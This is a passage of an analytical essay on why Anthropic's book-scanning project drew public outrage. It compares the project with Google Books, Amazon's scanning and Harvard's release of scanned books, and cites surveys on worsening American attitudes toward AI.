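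Secrecy was probably the main reason Anthropic's project became a scandal. Reporters kept quoting the line "We don't want it to be known," which sounded like a confession even though the scanning was lawful. Secrecy also left Anthropic without allies. When critics attacked Google, the president of a major university publicly defended it because her library was a partner. Anthropic's suppliers had only made a sale and owed it no loyalty, and some did not know what they had been part of. By the time Anthropic had to answer questions about rare books, others had already described the project publicly.

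Google's project also benefited the public, since even people who disliked the company could use it to find books. Anthropic offered nothing similar. This benefit did little to placate authors, who sued Google within a year of the project's announcement. It mattered more to librarians and ordinary readers, which may be why Google's opponents never turned the wider public against it.

Piracy worsened the public's view of Anthropic, partly because journalists covered it together with the book scanning. The Spectator described the company as having moved on from "straightforward online piracy" to the "perfectly legal but wanton destruction" of printed books. Readers who already think of Anthropic as a thief are likely to see even its lawful purchases as a cleverer form of theft. But Amazon's scanning drew similar criticism in August 2026, in reports that did not accuse it of pirating the books,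 so cutting up books can evidently anger people even without piracy.

Harvard released its Google-scanned books to AI developers for training in the same month as the Bartz order, and this caused no outcry comparable to the one over Project Panama. The Harvard books were out of copyright and still on the shelf, and the university announced what it was doing. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered, but it suggests that hostility to AI does not fully explain the reaction to Project Panama.

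The public mood about AI had worsened, however. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and that half say they are worried. Gallup found that attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. News of the scanning therefore first came out while opinion was still fairly warm, and resurfaced after it had cooled. Neither survey asked about books, and the outcry may have added a little to the anger Rutgers measured in August.
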